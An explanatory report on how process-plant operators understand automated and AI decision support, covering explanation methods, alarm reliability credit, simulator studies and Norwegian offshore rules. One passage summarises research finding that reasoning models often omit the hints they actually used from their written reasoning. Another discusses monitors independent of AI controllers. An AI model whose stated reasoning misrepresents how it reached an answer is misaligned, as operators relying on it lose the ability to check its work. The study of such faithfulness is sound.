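The condition shown on a first-out display is not necessarily the root cause. Suppose an electrical fault stops the oil pump. The display reads "lubricating oil pressure very low", which is true, but a technician who goes looking for a leak will waste an hour. The trip logic has no input from the pump's electrical supply, so the display cannot show the electrical fault. The recorded order of events can also be unreliable. A controller that reads its inputs every 100 milliseconds cannot determine which of two events in the same interval came first,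 and if the clocks of two systems differ by half a second, a combined event list can put the consequence before the cause.

### Which limit is holding the load down?

For model predictive control, the most useful single fact is often which limit is binding, meaning which one stops the controller from going further. Suppose the turbine's exhaust temperature in °C is 400 + 8L, where L is the load in megawatts. The limit is 600 °C and the demand is 28 MW. The controller has to satisfy

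400 + 8L ≤ 600, so L ≤ 25

The turbine controller stops at 25 MW because meeting the full demand of 28 MW would raise the exhaust temperature to 624 °C, which is above the limit. Each extra degree of headroom would allow another 0.125 MW. A display could read "load held at 25 MW by exhaust temperature, demand 28 MW".

The figure of 0.125 MW per degree is a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) multiplier. It measures how much better the controller could do if someone relaxed a limit slightly, and it is zero for any limit that is not binding. Many controllers already calculate these multipliers while searching for the best move, so an explanation based on them comes from the calculation that produced the decision rather than from a second model.

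The raw number needs careful interpretation. If the controller minimises the square of the shortfall rather than the shortfall itself, the multiplier in this example becomes 2 × 3 × 0.125 = 0.75, in units that mean nothing to an operator. The rate also holds only until another limit takes over. If the compressor's top speed corresponds to 27 MW, only the first 16 of the 24 degrees of headroom help. The multiplier reflects the load lost to the temperature limit but not what the limit protects, so an operator could easily read "0.125 MW per degree" as an argument for raising the limit.

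Drifting thermocouples would give both the controller and the display the wrong temperature. If they read 8 °C too high, the load stops at 24 MW when the exhaust is actually at 592 °C, and the platform loses a megawatt unnecessarily.

A controller sometimes acts on a forecast when no current reading is near a limit, so the explanation has to include the forecast and the limit that would otherwise be crossed. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse at 22 °C with an upper limit of 25 °C. The forecast sunshine would take it to 28 °C three steps later, so the controller starts cooling now. On the platform, a predictive controller might reduce the load in the morning because of a forecast for the afternoon. An operator who checks the present values would find them all normal and might reasonably suspect a fault.

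### An automatic explainer and its test results

Naagarajan and colleagues built software that produces such explanations from three kinds of evidence. The first is a map of the physics, in which arrows show whether an increase in one quantity raises or lowers another. The others are the KKT multipliers and three months of operating records, which the software searches for delayed effects, such as heating that comes two hours after a drop in outside temperature.

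The software then checks five possible reasons in a fixed order and keeps the first that the evidence supports: a safety limit was active, cheaper alternatives were not feasible, the action prevents a future violation, it brings an economic benefit, or it matches past patterns. To check a limit, the software solves the control problem again to test whether the violation would occur without the action. A language model, GPT-4o, is used only at the end, to turn the result into sentences.

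In one case, a greenhouse controller switched on the heating at 05:30. LIME, a general method for explaining learned models, attributed this to low temperatures inside and outside. The new software's explanation was that, without heating, the greenhouse would fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its 18 °C minimum. An operator can check this prediction against the forecast.

The tests covered 176 scenarios from a greenhouse, a building's heating and ventilation, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant benchmark. Naagarajan and colleagues describe the chemical data as operational, but the data set they cite is a simulation. The main score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely an explanation matches one that a person wrote:

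| Method | Greenhouse | Building | Chemical process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Causal Abduction | 0.478 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| The same, without the search of past records | 0.324 | 0.216 | 0.415 |
| LIME | 0.311 | 0.225 | 0.356 |
| SHAP, another general method | 0.304 | 0.206 | 0.308 |

The headline improvement of 53 per cent over LIME was measured in the greenhouse. In the chemical process, which is most like the platform, the improvement was 14 per cent. The software also scored slightly better there without the search of past records, which weakens the paper's claim that every source of evidence is essential. Naagarajan and colleagues call the scores modest for safety-critical use. They report about 0.88 after two or three days of tuning for a particular plant, but because the tuning was done afterwards, that score needs to be confirmed on new cases.

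Experts gave the explanations 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy and 3.08 for usefulness. Their ratings agreed only weakly, scoring 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The explanation was incomplete in 8 per cent of scenarios. Naagarajan and colleagues leave trials with working operators to future research, so nobody yet knows whether the software improves decisions. They also warn that the software may mislead operators during sensor faults, when a good explanation would be particularly useful.

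### What is a warning from a learned detector worth?

For a fault detector, the operator first needs to know how likely the warning is to be right. Suppose the platform's bearing has a fault in one hour out of every 1,000. The detector raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the hours with a fault, and in 1 per cent of the healthy ones. By Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are real = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

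In 100,000 hours there would be 100 hours with a fault, and the detector would catch 99 of them. It would also raise 999 false alarms in the 99,900 healthy hours. Only about 9 per cent of its alarms would therefore be real, even though the supplier could truthfully advertise 99 per cent detection. Raising detection to 100 per cent would hardly change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent of healthy hours would raise it to about 50 per cent.

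The calculation treats each hour separately. Real faults tend to last, so an alarm that persists for a day is more credible than one that comes and goes.

Feature attribution, the commonest kind of explanation, estimates how much each reading contributed to an output. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the current readings, runs the detector on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a shared gain. Suppose the detector normally gives a 2 per cent fault risk. High vibration alone would raise it to 12 per cent, high bearing temperature alone to 6 per cent, and both together to 30 per cent. SHAP averages the contribution of each reading over the two orders in which they could be added:

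vibration = [(12 − 2) + (30 − 6)] / 2 = 17 points

temperature = [(6 − 2) + (30 − 12)] / 2 = 11 points

The two add up to the full 28-point rise. A bar chart of such values is quick to read and shows a technician which bearing to check.

But the 17 points describe how the detector reached its result, not the condition of the bearing. If the oil cooler has failed and the detector has no reading from it, the chart will attribute the result to the hot bearing. When two readings rise and fall together, as vibration and load often do, the method may split the contribution between them in a way that has little to do with the physics. LIME's altered copies can include physically impossible states, such as a turbine at full load with a cold exhaust, for which the detector's output means very little. Naagarajan and colleagues add that both methods usually attribute a predictive controller's action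 to its current state, and so miss the forecast that prompted it.

Attribution also adds little to the 9 per cent probability of a real fault. Learning that high vibration set off the alarm does not make a fault much more likely, because the alarm was already based on the vibration reading. New evidence, such as an oil sample, can change the probability much more. If samples contain metal particles in 90 per cent of real faults and 5 per cent of healthy hours, a positive sample raises the probability from 9 to 64 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to about 1 per cent. An attribution is therefore most useful for showing the operator where to look for evidence that the detector did not use. It can also expose a false alarm straight away, for example if the leading bar belongs to a sensor that a technician disturbed that morning.

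A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the alarm not to occur, such as "no warning if vibration were below 4 millimetres per second". Operators can compare that with the present reading without knowing statistics. However, one alarm may have many such explanations, and some may describe combinations of readings that the machine cannot reach. Operators may also treat the threshold as a target. Reducing the load until the vibration falls to 3.9 would silence the warning, but the bearing would still be damaged.

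### What process operators ask for

*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* is a guidebook from EXPLAIN, a European project with 15 partners that ran from 2022 to 2025. The partners interviewed operators and tried prototypes with them in industries such as power generation, pulp and mining. The engineering company ABB developed the power-station prototype with the German firm LEAG. It combined several methods on one dashboard for analysing anomalies.

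Power-plant operators rated feature importance as the most helpful part of a prototype dashboard, because it would guide the field operator to the source of the problem. Most also found its counterfactuals very helpful. These showed how a signal should have looked beside how it did look, a comparison that operators otherwise had to make by hand. They wanted the dashboard available on demand rather than always displayed, and they insisted that AI should only alert them and leave the judgement to them.

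Operators repeatedly valued comparisons with past cases, especially when a logbook entry showed how a colleague had solved the problem. For the bearing detector, "three of the last 33 warnings like this were real" would convey the 9 per cent more clearly than a formula, provided that someone recorded the outcomes. Presentation also matters, as historical trends drawn over the current ones confused some users of an ore-processing dashboard.

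The guidebook also advises designers to show how uncertain a prediction is, though participants varied in how well they understood the shaded bands that the prototype used for this. It also describes a mismatch between operators, who think in terms of causes, and feature importance, which is often based on correlations. Better graphics alone will not remove this mismatch. An operator who knows that a valve change takes hours to affect a pulp digester will distrust a chart that attributes a prediction to the reading from a minute ago, and may well be right.

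The project also found that designers treat the detector and its explainer as separate models, but operators often do not. Operators on the platform may therefore distrust a sound warning because its explanation is poor, or trust a poor warning because its explanation is fluent. These findings all concern what people liked in prototypes, and the earlier experiments on transparency showed that operators can like a display and still miss more deviations with it.

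### Assistants that answer in sentences

In April 2026, the automation supplier Honeywell released Experion Operations Assistant, a control-room tool that works with the company's existing control system. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) describes it as capturing knowledge of a particular site and using language models to warn operators of developing problems. Honeywell's brochure shows a "runway" of scheduled activities and possible anomalies, and an alarm screen that gathers critical readings and likely effects upstream and downstream. Control Global's *Chevron digitalizes operator knowledge* describes related work at Chevron, which wants to retain experienced operators' knowledge after they leave.

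The performance figures come from the vendor and its customers. Honeywell's release reports that, in pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies, the assistant's predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm would have occurred. An earlier announcement in Magazine Industry USA gave preliminary results from a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas, where the assistant forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes ahead. *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, a later account in Control Global from the user's side, reports that operators had acted on at least two of the AI's alerts. A ten-minute warning is valuable if it is right, but lead times do not show how many alerts were false or how many upsets the assistant missed. Without those counts, an operator cannot judge how much to trust the next alert.

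A language model can give a wrong reason as fluently as a right one. If an operator asks why the turbine tripped, the model might answer that a blocked filter lowered the oil pressure, because maintenance manuals often describe that fault, even if the plant's data contains nothing about a filter. Requiring the model to cite its evidence makes this error easier to catch, because the operator can open the event list and see that it contains only "oil pressure very low". A citation can still mislead if it leads to a superseded drawing, or to a real reading that does not support the conclusion.

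Asking the model to show its reasoning is a weaker safeguard, because the written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint to reach their answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Newer models may do better, and results from exam questions may not carry over to plant upsets. Still, an operator should not treat a model's written reasoning as a log of what the software did.

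A safer design uses conventional software to find the facts and a language model only to interpret the question and explain what the software found. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (2026) describes such an assistant at two gas-fired power stations whose computers have no outside connection. The software turns the plant's control logic into a network of 221,406 linked items and retrieves the part that bears on a question. In a benchmark, the assistant processed a twentieth as much text as the approach it replaced, the typical waiting time was a third as long, and repeated runs returned exactly the same items.

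That solves the problem of invented logic, but the logic shows only what could have caused a trip. Establishing the actual cause still requires measurements and engineering judgement. The evidence is also limited. The benchmark centred on one alarm in one vendor's format, another language model graded the answers, and the only field example replayed a single past incident. The paper did not measure whether operators responded faster.

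### AI support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Experiments at a simulated formaldehyde plant did measure how people responded. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering with some staff, and divided them into four groups of 23. The first group had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less critical alarms, the third also had on-screen procedures, and the fourth had AI support as well. The analysis included 87 participants.

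The AI support detected a fault early, described its possible consequences and gave a short list of recovery steps adapted to the situation. Each participant faced three scenarios. In the simplest, automatic pressure control failed on a methanol tank. In the next, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply and the backup started slowly. In the hardest, a cooling fault could overheat the reactor, and alarms filled the screen. The participant had to hold the temperature for 18 minutes until a field operator could fix the fault.

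The table compares the group with AI support with the group that had everything else:

| Measure | Pressure control fails | Nitrogen supply fails | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter | Shorter | No significant difference |
| Recovery time | Shorter | Shorter | Not applicable |
| Accuracy of the control setting | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
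| Number of alarms | Fewer | Fewer | No significant difference |
| Alarms acknowledged | Fewer | No significant difference | More |
| Share of people who failed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the alarm flood, the only significant change with AI support was that people acknowledged more alarms (p = 0.018). Amazu and colleagues made ten comparisons in that scenario. If the AI had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about one in six. With 21 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit. It does show that clear gains in simple upsets don't guarantee a gain in a complicated one. Filtering the alarms, a much older idea, lowered the failure rate in the flood (p = 0.034), but participants with filtered alarms set the controls less accurately.

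In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used the same simulator to compare two groups, 47 people in total, one with AI suggestions and one without. The two set-ups match the third and fourth groups above, so the study probably shares participants with the larger one and should not count as independent confirmation. People with the AI reported less workload and reacted faster, but the plant recovered about equally well in both groups. According to the abstract, situation awareness increased with the AI, but in the results section both situation awareness and overall performance were lower with it. The lower overall performance conflicts with the findings of Amazu and colleagues, who found better overall performance with AI in the two simpler scenarios.

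Eye tracking showed that people with AI support looked more at its suggestions and less at the full procedures, which may explain the lower awareness. Some followed only the AI, while others checked it against the procedure. Those who rated the AI as easier to understand tended to have higher situation awareness, but a correlation among about two dozen people cannot show that the explanation caused this.

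These results don't isolate the effect of explaining, because the fourth group received an earlier warning, a shorter procedure and a reason together. The early warning alone could account for the faster reactions. Abbas and colleagues describe one safeguard that designers could copy. A learned model proposes an exact control value, and a separate model built from expert knowledge calculates an acceptable range. If the value falls outside the range, the operator sees only the range.

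### When seconds count

Markussen (2024), in *Responsible use of AI i the petroleum industry*, a set of conference slides from DNV, calls explanations of recommended actions essential for building trust but "not very useful in time-critical systems". Reading times support his point about time-critical systems. The greenhouse explanation from Hierarchical Causal Abduction is 44 words long, so an operator reading 200 words a minute would need 13 seconds to read it, and longer to check it. A vessel drifting off position may leave the operator 30 seconds in total, and a compressor surge leaves no time to read.

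His judgement is too sweeping if it includes very short messages. These helped the nuclear crews at Halden respond faster, and a few words beside the relevant valve can work even when a paragraph would not.

Markussen's slides suggest several replacements for longer explanations. The AI should check itself and warn the operator when its data or performance has deteriorated, and a critical system may also need a separate monitor. On the platform, a self-check might display "surge margin unreliable" when the flow signal stops changing. A separate monitor would need its own flow transmitter. The operator then has to recognise a state and carry out a prepared action, which takes far less time than judging the AI's reasoning.

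The AI should also communicate its uncertainty, and operators should have a picture of the process that does not depend on the AI. Markussen asks whether an operator in a remote control room can verify the AI's assessment independently. If every measurement reaches the shore through the same software, a second screen does not provide an independent check. Operators also need to learn in training how the system reaches its decisions, so that they already have a mental model when the alarm sounds. Markussen acknowledges that there is little human-factors research on AI in time-critical systems, so these proposals rest mainly on engineering experience.

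## How far can safety depend on an operator's understanding?

When engineers estimate how often an accident will happen, they can count an operator's response to an alarm as one of the plant's protections. They give it a probability of failure on demand, as they would for a shut-off valve. The reduction in risk they can claim for the response is small, and it depends more on time, equipment and the kind of action required than on how clever the operator is.

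### What a response to an alarm is worth

Engineers picture a plant's protection as layers around the process. *Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511* reproduces the layers in IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems. In order, they are the process design, the control system and its alarms, preventive systems such as trips, systems that limit the damage, and the emergency response of the plant and the community. Operator supervision appears in more than one layer. If engineers' calculations credited the same operator in each of those layers, the engineers would be relying on someone who had just misread the situation to read it correctly a moment later.

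On the example platform, gas passes through a scrubber before it reaches the export compressor. This is a vessel in which liquid drops out of the gas and drains away. Suppose the drain valve sticks shut and the liquid rises. If it reached the compressor, it could wreck the machine and release gas. A high-level alarm gives the operator a chance to open a second drain, and at a very high level the safety instrumented system trips the compressor. If the valve sticks 0.1 times a year, the operator fails one time in 10 and the safety instrumented system fails one time in 100, the result is

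0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 accidents a year

or one in 10,000 years. Without the operator's credit, it is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000 years. A company that had to meet the lower figure without counting on the operator would need a safety system that failed only once in 1,000 demands.

HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives one failure in 10 as the usual assumption for an operator in a well-designed system. A company that takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly reviews all three, might achieve one in 100, but no better.

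HSE also lists the conditions that EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, sets for a safety alarm. The alarm should be independent of the control system, unless that system is designed for safety duty. It should stand out from other alarms, have the highest priority and stay visible while it is active. The operator should be trained in a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same. The company should state and verify the workload and performance it claims. Practice under IEC 61511 also requires that the operator have enough time to act.

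An instruction such as "Open the second drain when this alarm sounds" meets these conditions, but "Find out why the compressor is slowing down and respond accordingly" does not, because the right action depends on the cause. Credit is therefore given to the responses that require the least understanding when the alarm sounds. Operators still need to understand the plant for everything else they do, but the calculation does not include that understanding.

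Under IEC 61511, a company can claim that an alarm response reduces risk by up to a factor of 10 without designing the alarm to the standard. To claim more, it has to design the whole chain to the standard, including the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses. Markussen and colleagues give the same maximum for any barrier that a person has to activate. In its podcast, the safety consultancy Kenexis describes the same maximum for the ordinary control system, and a limit of two such claims in any one accident scenario.

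The alarm equipment uses up part of this allowance. In the example calculations of *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, the hardware alone contributes 0.045 to the probability of failure if the alarm runs on an ordinary control system, and 0.024 if it runs on safety-rated equipment. With ordinary hardware and an operator who fails one time in 10, the whole response fails with a probability of

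1 − (0.955 × 0.9) ≈ 0.14

which is already worse than the 0.1 in the scrubber calculation. A claim of one failure in 100 would be impossible with either set of hardware, even if the operator never made a mistake.

### The price of a wrong belief

Human reliability analysis replaces the standard one in 10 with an estimate for a particular task. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) dates from 1985. An analyst picks the closest of nine types of task, each with a base probability of error, and then looks for conditions that make errors more likely. Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, explain that each condition has a multiplier for its worst case, which the analyst scales by the proportion that applies. With multipliers m and proportions p, the formula is

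error probability = base × [(m₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(m₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

One of HEART's conditions is a mismatch between the operator's model of the world and the one the designer imagined. Its multiplier is 8. Suppose the platform's operator half believes that the second drain opens automatically when the level gets high. HEART's base error is 0.003 for moving a system to a new state by following a procedure with some checking. If the analyst applies half of the mismatch and one-fifth of the multiplier of 11 for shortage of time, the factors are (8 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 4.5 and (11 − 1) × 0.2 + 1 = 3, so

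0.003 × 4.5 × 3 ≈ 0.04

Without the mistaken belief, the result would be 0.009. Correcting the belief would reduce the actual risk considerably, but the company's official risk figure might not change, because both values are below 0.1, the lowest value it may claim.

The result depends heavily on the analyst's choices. Applying the mismatch in full would give 0.07. The type of task chosen matters even more. HEART's base error probability for a complex task requiring a high level of comprehension and skill is 0.16, and the same two conditions would raise it to 2.16. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the analyst would have to treat failure as certain.

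An operator who firmly believes that the drain opens by itself will probably get the task wrong every time, rather than once in 25 times as a probability of 0.04 suggests. Colleagues they train may do the same. If the whole crew shares the belief, the operator's response provides no protection on any shift, and the accident frequency is 0.001 a year. A false belief can also lead to a harmful action, as it probably did with the brass rods on the Ocean Ranger. The scrubber calculation leaves out this danger because it treats a failed response as inaction.

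The evidence for HEART's multipliers is weak. Williams, who created the method, and Bell searched about 25,000 papers and other sources for experiments with at least 10 people in each condition, representative participants and usable error counts. Only 180 papers qualified. Bell and Williams judged 32 of the 38 original conditions and their multipliers fit for purpose, in some cases only because they found no new evidence against them. They set the maximum multipliers using the clustering of results and expert judgement of the worst case. They raised the multiplier for displays and procedures with inconsistent meanings from 1.2 to 3 based on a few studies.

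Bell and Williams argue that the effects exist and that only their size is in question. They cite validation studies in which HEART's results broadly agreed with known data. That is a reasonable basis for comparing two alarm designs, but a poor one for treating 0.04 as a property of the crew. They put the effect of boredom at about 1.4, compared with 11 for time pressure, but they excluded studies that measured only reaction times. A bored supervisor who notices a problem too late may therefore not count as having made an error.

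Petro-HRA, a method developed for the Norwegian petroleum industry, uses the same starting error probability of 0.01 and the same time multipliers as the earlier estimates for vessels losing position. Analysts rate nine factors, including time, training, procedures and the human-machine interface. There is no separate factor for a wrong mental model, so they have to account for one in the ratings for training or the interface. A time multiplier of 10 gives an error probability of 0.1 before any allowance for a false belief, whereas HEART gave 0.04 for a shortage of time and a false belief together. The two methods define a shortage of time differently, so neither figure disproves the other, but a company could pass or fail its risk target depending on which method it chose.

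### Ten minutes to notice, understand and act

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, estimate that an operator in a critical situation can need 10 minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. They base this on EEMUA 191, which they cite as allowing for six high-priority alarms an hour. They suggest two minutes as an exceptional minimum. The highly experienced pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took that long to decide what to do after birds disabled their engines, and then ditched in the Hudson River. Johnsen and Park think operators should not be blamed if they had less than three to 10 minutes to understand a new situation.

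Ten minutes is a sensible planning figure but not a measured response time. The limit of six alarms an hour describes how much work an operator can handle. An operator can respond much faster to one clear alarm if the response is well practised, while a new problem with no prepared response could take longer.

Suppose the liquid in the scrubber takes 15 minutes to rise from the alarm to the trip level, and the second drain needs three minutes to stop the rise. The operator then has 12 minutes to act, which is enough by Johnsen and Park's estimate. If an upset upstream doubles the rate of rise, the liquid reaches the trip level in seven and a half minutes, and the operator has only four and a half. The alarm and the operator's knowledge are the same in both cases, but the company can justify the credit only in the first. Compressor surge develops in a fraction of a second, so no amount of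 understanding would justify any credit for it.

The time of day also affects the operator's response. Bell and Williams estimate that people are most reliable at about 16:00 and least reliable at about 03:00, and that the two differ by a factor of about 2.4. Risk calculations normally use the same figure for operators on day and night shifts.

### Knowing the process and knowing the algorithm

Engineers can write alarm responses only for faults they have foreseen, and an AI system can fail without raising any alarm. Someone may then have to recognise the danger from the process itself. For this reason, Markussen and colleagues consider it more important in most cases to understand the process than the algorithm. They also want detection to be completely independent of the system that contains the AI, because nobody can rely on software to report a danger that it caused.

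Suppose an AI controller sets the scrubber's drain valve. An operator who knows that three cubic metres an hour are entering the vessel and almost nothing is leaving can tell that liquid is building up, without knowing anything about the network. They could not work this out from how engineers trained the network. Knowledge of the algorithm is more useful in advance. For example, if the training data included no cold starts, the operator should watch the level more closely during one. An experiment could test whether process knowledge is more useful during a fault by teaching one group about the process and another about the algorithm, then giving both the same faults.

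Operators who understand the process still depend on accurate readings. Suppose the level transmitter sticks at a normal value. The AI controller receives a steady level and keeps the drain nearly shut. The alarm uses the same transmitter, so it does not sound. The operator sees a normal level on the screen and reasonably concludes that all is well. An explanation of the algorithm would not help either, because the algorithm is responding correctly to the reading it receives.

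The operator could still discover the fault by comparing how much liquid enters the scrubber with how much leaves it, but would need flow measurements that don't share the fault and a reason to check them. Markussen and colleagues warn that poor data can mislead the software and the operator at the same time, and that small deviations that people can miss matter more when a plant runs close to its limits. They suggest comparing the AI's results with those of a different technology. They also note that a manual override is not an independent barrier if it runs on the same hardware as the AI.

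A shared transmitter also invalidates the earlier multiplication. Suppose half of the safety system's failures come from a transmitter that also feeds the operator's alarm. In those cases the operator receives no alarm and cannot help. In the other half, the operator still fails one time in 10:

0.1 × (0.005 + 0.005 × 0.1) = 0.00055 accidents a year

This is more than five times the original figure, even though the safety system is as reliable as before. Better training would barely reduce it, because the shared transmitter contributes 0.0005 to the total. A separate transmitter for the alarm would remove most of the increase.

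### The case for removing the operator

In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), of the Norwegian energy company Equinor, criticise proposals for managing AI that rely too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier. They argue that such proposals assume human oversight is feasible. They want companies to assess AI with the methods already used for barriers. AI could itself act as a barrier by shutting down equipment, monitor the condition of other barriers, or help operators diagnose a fault when many alarms appear at once. It could also lose accuracy over time, erode operators' skills or leave people unsure who is responsible for a task. The paper sets out a framework but does not test it on a plant.

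The scrubber calculation supports replacing the operator in simple cases. If an independent automatic device opened the second drain and failed one time in 100, the accident frequency would fall to 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, a tenth of the figure with an operator. The tasks for which operators earn credit are often the easiest to automate, because the response is simple, obvious and always the same. Markussen and colleagues likewise expect that a company introducing AI may have to activate a safety function automatically rather than rely on a person, which would require more sensors and more advanced logic.

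The operator is harder to replace when the cause of a problem is unclear or nobody has prepared a response. The company could let the plant trip, but shutting down and restarting carry their own dangers. HSE notes that operators who respond to early alarms reduce the number of times the safety system has to act. Without operators, it would therefore have to act more often unless something else dealt with the early signs of trouble.

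### A reasoning model on a simulated plant

In the August 2026 preprint *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, Alhazmi, of the Saudi chemical company SABIC, tests whether AI could take over this work. The tests used the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant and a general-purpose reasoning model, which is a language model that works through intermediate steps before answering. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with no special training for the task.

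Alhazmi tested 13 scenarios, each with three patterns of measurement noise, making 39 runs of up to 48 simulated hours. Five scenarios needed no intervention. In another five, a disturbance caused a trip under basic control. The last three required a change in product grade that basic control could not achieve. Basic control kept the plant within its hard limits in 24 runs and tripped in the other 15, while the reasoning model kept the plant within those limits in all 39.

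The model proposed actions but could not move valves directly. Software called it when a new alarm sounded and every two hours, up to 12 times per run. The model received a summary of alarms, trends and margins, and could simulate an action before proposing it. It then chose one of 12 diagnoses and one action. The options were to change a target within set limits, switch on a protective function, start one of four prepared procedures, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown, which counted as a failure. A separate program checked each proposal against fixed limits. For changes to targets or protective functions, it also simulated the next six hours and could veto the action. After a rejection, the model could revise its proposal once.

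The comparison with basic control makes the result look stronger than it is. Alhazmi created the basic version by disabling two protective functions from a published control strategy, and selected disturbances that tripped the plant without them but not with them. The model could switch both functions back on. The table shows the 15 runs in which basic control tripped:

| Control of the plant | Stayed within hard limits | Identified the cause |
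|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 0 of 15 | – |
| Full published control strategy | 15 of 15 | – |
| Fixed table of rules responding to alarms | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Reasoning model | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

A simple rule table was enough to keep the plant running, and every scenario could be handled with a response that engineers had already prepared. The model's advantage was in diagnosis, although Alhazmi counted a diagnosis as correct if the model gave the right answer at any point in the run, even after several wrong ones. Diagnosis could still matter on a real plant, where someone has to repair the fault.

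The study provides less evidence about the checking program. When Alhazmi removed it, the model still succeeded in all 39 runs. He takes this as evidence that the good decisions came from the model, but it also means that these runs hardly tested the safeguard, whose simulation never vetoed an action in the main experiment. Across four configurations using three models, three of 156 runs ended in a trip. One model mistook a feed disturbance for a sticking valve, another intervened when the plant would have recovered by itself, and in the third run the model abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one. In the last two, the program approved each action separately and did not detect the danger of the whole sequence. The models also acted in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no action, though only once with serious consequences.

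The sample is too small to justify even the credit usually given to an operator. Fifteen successes in 15 runs show with 95 per cent confidence only that the probability of failure is below about 18 per cent, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Even this bound assumes that the runs were independent, although they came from five scenarios, each repeated three times.

The model also depended on what the summary contained, much as an operator depends on a display. At first, the summary listed the target and actual product grade but not the difference between them. In one scenario, the model left the grade far from its target in all three runs. After Alhazmi added the difference, the model corrected the grade every time.

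No run included a faulty sensor, the problem that can defeat both an operator and an AI controller. The summary included checks on whether material entering and leaving the plant balanced, which might reveal a false reading, but the experiment did not test them. Alhazmi did not compare the model with human operators or claim that it met a safety standard. The safety instrumented system would stay in place above the model. A more informative experiment would give trained operators and the model the same faults, including misleading sensors and situations for which nobody had prepared a response.

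### Moving the operator ashore

The Norwegian company Aker BP plans to have operators in a Stavanger control room run the three platforms of its Yggdrasil development, which is more than 150 kilometres off the country's coast. Two of the platforms will normally have nobody on board, and the company hopes to leave the third empty for periods. It plans to use AI for work such as detecting anomalies and scheduling, and eventually wants to start the plant with one button. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at the supplier Siemens Energy, describes these plans in the trade magazine POWER and writes that human operators must retain final authority. Yggdrasil is an example of how companies now design remote operation, but production was planned to start in 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design works.

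Moving people ashore reduces the harm an accident can do, even if accidents are just as frequent. If the scrubber accident happened 0.0001 times a year and people were on board one day in 10, it would happen with people present only 0.00001 times a year, assuming it was equally likely on any day. But people may visit for maintenance or to deal with a fault, when an accident may be more likely, so the benefit could be smaller.

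Remote operation also makes independent detection harder, because operators in Stavanger cannot hear a compressor change pitch or walk over to read a gauge on the scrubber. If the communications link fails, they cannot receive the alarm or open the second drain. Until the link is restored, the scrubber calculation cannot include operator action, and the trip on the platform has to work without it.

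## What do regulators and standards require operators to understand?

Most rules require operators to know an automated system's limits and to be able to follow what it is doing, interpret its output and intervene. The law rarely requires them to understand how the system reaches its decisions. The clearest requirements to understand the logic itself apply to trips and nuclear control rooms, and they predate the current rules on AI.

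The rules also differ in how binding they are. A regulator can order a company to obey a regulation. A standard is a technical document agreed by a committee of specialists, and it usually binds a company only if a law or contract refers to it. Guidance describes what an authority considers good practice, and a company may do something else if it can justify the choice.

### Norway's regulations and Havtil's reading of them

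Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective* explains that Norwegian offshore regulations mostly state what level of safety a company must achieve, without prescribing how. Separate guidelines describe ways to achieve it and often cite standards. Havtil considers that the regulations already cover AI because they do not depend on the technology used.

In May 2025, Havtil wrote to the companies to explain what this means in practice. Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025) sets the text of existing regulations beside examples of how they may apply. The regulations are binding, but the examples are guidance. These provisions bear most directly on the operator:

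| Provision | What the regulation requires | How Havtil applies it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities Regulations, section 21 | Equipment that reduces the risk of mistakes affecting safety; information that is correct and easy to understand | Transparency and explainability in the interface; clear display of limitations and uncertainty; support for quick action in normal and critical situations |
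| Management Regulations, section 16 | Risk analyses with a clear purpose and stated limitations, presented in a balanced way | Users know the characteristics of safety-related AI and receive its results with the necessary nuance |
| Activities Regulations, section 31 | Control staff can efficiently collect and process information at all times | Users can monitor and control safely and effectively, with enough competent people on duty |
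| Activities Regulations, section 23 | Training and drills that keep staff able to handle disturbances and accidents | The same requirement for people who use AI |
| Management Regulations, section 5 | Staff know which barriers exist, what they are for and what performance they need | AI that forms part of a barrier meets the same requirements as any other technology |
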